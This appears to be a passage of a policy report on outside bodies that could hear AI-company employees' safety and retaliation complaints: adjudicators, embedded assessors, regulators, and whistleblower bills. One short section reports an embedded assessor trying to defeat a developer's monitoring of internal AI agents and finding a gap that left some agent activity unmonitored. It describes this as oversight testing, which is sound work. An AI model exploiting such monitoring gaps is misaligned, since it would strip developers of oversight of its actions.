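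Cost should not prevent a large developer from copying the model. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI, a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI developers, was raising $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, an adjudicator with a staff of six would cost about $2.8 million a year. A $70 million trust could cover that indefinitely by paying out 4 per cent annually. With a smaller trust, the adjudicator might have to ask the company for more money just after ruling against it.

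The Oversight Board allows itself about 90 days for an ordinary case and up to 30 days for an urgent one, though it can decide an urgent case in as little as two days. A complaint about a launch would nearly always need a decision at the faster end of that range, so a panel hearing such complaints would need a different design.

An adjudicator's binding decisions are valuable only if someone can enforce them. A developer could promise in every employment contract to obey them, so that an employee who won could ask a court to hold the company to that promise. Without such a term, the adjudicator would depend on the company's fear of embarrassment, which is probably strongest when the public is watching, but most complaints about unreleased models are secret.

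### Assessors who work inside the company

Embedded assessors belong to an outside organisation but work inside the company, usually in its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving them access similar to what employees doing comparable work have. The assessors would examine how a developer monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally, and whether its models tend to deceive people or otherwise misbehave.

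The first such assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the company's monitoring systems. One of the faults METR found had left some agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, which suggests that an outsider working inside a company can get results quickly.

The second was METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI, which took six days although they had planned to finish in two. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the work and its terms.

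Charnock and colleagues want assessors to stay at a company permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations and the largest banks. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings it merely disliked, and the assessors would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

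If assessors found something serious, they would report it in stages:

1. They would take it to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who would have to oversee the company's response.
2. They would take serious or unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).
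3. They would take exceptional cases to a government body if the company still did not respond properly.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers adopt the first two stages now and add the third as the practice matures. They acknowledge that a senior employee may want to play down an awkward finding, and that an oversight body needs enough independence and authority to compel action.

Those are serious weaknesses for an employee with a complaint. In the hypothetical example, the assessors would first report to the officer who approved the launch. The SSC might have approved it too, and the LTBT has no known power to order a test. Only the third stage goes outside the company, and companies may refuse to accept it while the whole arrangement is voluntary.

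Embedded assessors examine a company's systems, and the proposal does not have them decide employees' complaints. They would be more useful finding facts for an adjudicator. An assessor with the right access could check within a day whether a test ran for four days or ten, and could report the answer to the adjudicator without relying on the managers who stopped the test.

In interviews, employees may also tell assessors about concerns they have not raised with management, which Charnock and colleagues list as one of the difficulties of handling information. Employees could welcome this opportunity, but it could be risky for them, as the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR suggests. Any agreement with assessors should therefore spell out for staff, in writing, what they may share. The paper proposes protecting assessors from retaliation, and employees who talk to them need the same protection.

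In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes it as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

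They also promised to set up independent committees by 31 January 2027 to review how well they are keeping the agreement, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The report adds that the agreement is not legally binding and that the parties have yet to define fully which areas the new controls must monitor. A company could also ask its committee to hear appeals from employees, as long as the members had no part in launches. But the company might choose the members itself, and a non-binding agreement would not stop it from replacing them.

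Two weeks before the September commitment, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked for more in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026). They argued that audits must be both mandatory and independent. They listed whistleblower protections among other measures that deserved attention, not among their minimum requirements. This ranking is debatable, because auditors decide where to look partly from what insiders tell them.

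### Authorities that already accept reports

Insiders can report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act directly to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office afterwards through a secure inbox.

The AI Office has far stronger powers than any private body discussed above. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

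However, an employee who files a report does not become a party to a case. The office decides whether to investigate and what to ask, and she has no right to a hearing where she can challenge the company's evidence. If the company punishes her, she has to go to a national court or authority. The reporting tool also needs staff who can recognise an urgent complaint, because an office that receives hundreds of messages may not open the important one until after the launch.

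California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, accepts reports from employees of AI companies. The Attorney General acts for the state, much as a prosecutor does, and a court decides the case. Separating these roles makes the process fairer, but an employee cannot force the Attorney General to take her case. A lawsuit would also be slow unless a judge granted an urgent order.

Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announces another public route, a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so the bill could help an employee whose company falsely told customers it had completed a test.

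### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The most detailed federal proposal for retaliation complaints is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

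In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) regard the second part as the bill's defining feature, because many serious AI risks are not yet illegal. It also sets a lower threshold than SB 53, which requires a catastrophic risk. Koch is a campaigner, but the comparison is accurate.

Under the bill, a dismissed employee would first complain to the US Labor Department, following a procedure borrowed from a law that protects airline workers. That law gives an employee 90 days to complain, and each side has to prove much the same things as under SB 53. The department can order the employer to reinstate the employee while the employer contests the finding.

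If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but she can sue only after complaining to the department, so the 90-day deadline is probably the one that matters in practice. Someone who spent four months on an internal appeal could miss it, which would benefit the company even if the delay was unintentional.

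An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation including her legal costs. An engineer on $300,000 a year who was out of work for two years would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest. The bill does not mention lost shares, so she might have to argue that they count as lost pay or other losses.

The bill would also stop companies from forcing employees into private arbitration first. An arbitrator is also an outside adjudicator, but an employee may have agreed to use one by signing a standard contract on her first day. Arbitration usually happens in private, so other employees would not learn how the company had behaved.

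The U.S. Senate bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors and people working for the employer who can deal with the problem. It does not cover reports to outside safety organisations such as METR, so it probably would not have protected Korbak for talking to METR alone. The same gap could affect other proposals in this section, because if a developer created an external ombudsman or adjudicator, its lawyers might argue that reports to the reviewer were unprotected since the reviewer did not work for the company. Congress could fix this by also protecting reports to any outside body that the employer has designated to receive complaints.

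Six senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792* page, last updated in June 2026, listed no action after the bill's referral to a committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in support, according to the committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Two of the sponsors offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress does not appear to have enacted either version by early December 2026.

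### Retaliation and danger need different judges

Even if the bill became law, a jury would decide whether the engineer reasonably believed there was a danger and whether the company punished her for reporting it. The bill would not give anyone the job of deciding whether a model was safe. If the engineer won, she would get her job back, but the company might still not have run the last six days of the test.

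Juries are well suited to questions of motive. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Jurors with no knowledge of AI could judge that dispute after hearing the witnesses and reading the emails.

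They would be badly placed to judge how dangerous the product was, because that requires understanding the tests and may have to be done before a launch date. The AI Office is better equipped to judge the danger, but it cannot reinstate an employee. If a company or legislature sets up one outside body for all complaints, it will probably be too slow for safety complaints or too informal for retaliation complaints. Two bodies that can share evidence would work better.

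### Reviewers whom a regulator appoints

In Britain, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, order a review by an outside "skilled person". This is usually a law, accounting or consulting firm.

The FCA decides what the review will cover. It can appoint the reviewer itself or approve one the firm proposes, and the firm pays either way. The firm and its service providers must give the reviewer any help the review reasonably requires, and a court can enforce this. The reviewer reports what happened but cannot punish anyone. The FCA decides whether to impose new requirements or start an investigation.

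The FCA typically orders a few dozen of these reviews a year. A narrow one may cost a firm tens of thousands of pounds, and the largest cost millions. Even an expensive review would be a minor cost for an AI developer with billions in revenue.

Even when a regulator-appointed reviewer finds mistreatment, publication can be delayed and managers may not be disciplined. In 2014 the FCA appointed the consultancy Promontory to review Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of struggling small businesses. Promontory's 2016 report found that the bank had treated many of them badly, but the public could not read the full report until a parliamentary committee published it in 2018. That year the FCA concluded that it could not discipline the managers, mainly because this kind of lending was largely unregulated.

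In AI, too, a reviewer might confirm everything an employee said about a reckless launch, and the regulator might still find that the company had broken no rule. Regulator-appointed reviews are therefore best for complaints about broken rules, unless the law also requires companies to keep risks to an acceptable level.

In 2018 two British regulators, the FCA and the Bank of England's supervisory arm, fined Barclays chief executive Jes Staley £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous whistleblowing letter. They also required Barclays to report to them each year on how it handled whistleblowing. An AI executive would probably be more reluctant to unmask an anonymous complainant if a regulator could fine them for trying.

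The UK has already extended skilled person's reports beyond finance. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require one on an online platform. The EU AI Office's power to appoint independent experts is the closest equivalent for AI developers, but those experts evaluate models, whereas finding out how a company handled a complaint could require interviews and personnel files.

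A full AI version would need a law that does at least six things:

- It would give a regulator the power to order a review in response to an employee's complaint, and to choose the reviewer.
- It would make the company and its contractors open their logs, systems and staff to the reviewer.
- It would protect employees who speak to the reviewer, whatever their confidentiality agreements say.
- It would let the reviewer give secrets to the regulator and forbid both to pass them on.
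- It would make the company pay a fee that the regulator sets.
- It would let the regulator hold a launch for a short, fixed period while the reviewer works.

The reviewers may also need protection. Bommasani and colleagues recommended to California that independent evaluators have a safe harbour, meaning protection from legal action over good-faith work. SB 53 does not give the Attorney General power to appoint such a reviewer.

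Three bills in Congress would create parts of an outside review system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. All three bills are mainly about testing models, but adding employees' complaints would be a fairly small change because the evaluators would already have much of the access they needed.

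OpenAI has supported the general approach. In September 2026 one of its top executives endorsed a plan to require third-party safety reviews of AI companies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Timing is a greater difficulty, because most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait".

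### Secrecy, expertise, delay and money

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. An outsider who visits to check one test may see a model's design on a whiteboard, and a competitor would pay well for that design. Anything a company shares may also become evidence in a later lawsuit, so its lawyers have reason to share as little as possible.

Charnock and colleagues suggest having reviewers work on the company's own computers, logging what they open, restricting the copies they take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. These measures deal with most of the risk of leaks. They can also go too far, because a company that controls a reviewer's notes can read them. Reviewers often need less access for a complaint than for a general assessment. To check whether a ten-day test ran for the full ten days, a reviewer needs the test logs and the framework but not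 the model's design.

Security is a stronger objection to outside review when the information is itself dangerous. An AI model's results on a biological weapons test might help someone make a weapon, and each extra reader adds some risk of theft. But a company can vet two or three outside specialists in advance, as it already vets its own staff. A frightened employee with nowhere to take a complaint could also be a bigger security risk than a vetted reviewer.

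People who understand both AI testing and fair procedure are rare. Kahn notes that AI companies use lucrative offers to lure away people with the right skills. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI after seven years at OpenAI, proposes mixed teams drawn from audit firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities. Such teams should work well for complaints, because one member can run the hearing while another reads the logs.

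A company could lose customers to a competitor while it waits for a ruling, and an employee could win after the model is already in use. A strict deadline helps both of them by letting the launch go ahead if the adjudicator has not ruled within a fixed number of days. But it also gives the company a reason to submit its evidence slowly, so a better rule would pause the deadline whenever the company is late.

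A broader pause is possible when several complaints point to the same problem. OpenAI has paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats asked it to continue the pause until independent oversight is in place. A pause that broad would be far out of proportion to one unfinished test.

The hardest problem is probably that somebody has to pay the reviewer. A trust, an industry levy or a fee set by a regulator is better than a payment the company can withhold. Charnock and colleagues would also ban payments that depend on the findings, and rotate reviewers so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. The drawback of rotation is that each new reviewer has to learn the company's systems.

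Reviewers can also have an incentive to prolong their work. In 2011 American regulators began ordering mortgage companies to hire consultants to look for wrongful foreclosures. The consultants had charged about $2 billion by early 2013, when the regulators replaced most of the reviews with a settlement in which the companies paid borrowers. A fixed fee would have reduced that incentive.

Public authorities also have conflicts of interest. A government is not a neutral judge of a delay if it uses the company's models in its armed forces or wants its own companies to beat foreign ones. An employee is therefore safer with more than one place to take a complaint.

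### The invented example outside the company

Suppose the engineer's employer has embedded assessors and a trust-funded adjudicator that can hold a launch for up to ten days. She complains on a Monday, a week before the launch. On Tuesday an assessor compares the framework with the logs and confirms that the test stopped on the fourth day. On Wednesday the adjudicator hears from the engineer and the safety officer. The officer argues that four days were enough, but the framework requires ten, so the adjudicator orders the company to finish the test.

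The remaining six days run from Thursday to the following Tuesday. If the company reads the results on Wednesday and finds nothing alarming, it can launch on Thursday, three days late. If the test has to restart, the delay is about a week. Either delay is small compared with the value of knowing the result.

The case would be harder if the framework let the officer shorten the test when he thought it was safe. The adjudicator would then have to decide whether the officer's judgment was reasonable, which might require a second biologist and most of the ten days.

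Suppose she goes instead to a regulator that can appoint a reviewer. The regulator has to read the complaint, find a qualified reviewer and agree on what the review will cover. Even if each step took only a week, the model would have been public for two weeks before the reviewer opened any logs, unless the regulator had used its power to delay the launch.

Unlike the adjudicator, the reviewer could examine every safety test from the past year, not only hers, and the company would have no right to refuse. If managers had cut five other tests short, the regulator could fine the company and make it repeat them all.

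If her manager moved her off the testing team afterwards, neither reviewer would be the right person to decide why. She would need a court that could hear the manager testify under oath and order the company to give her the job back.
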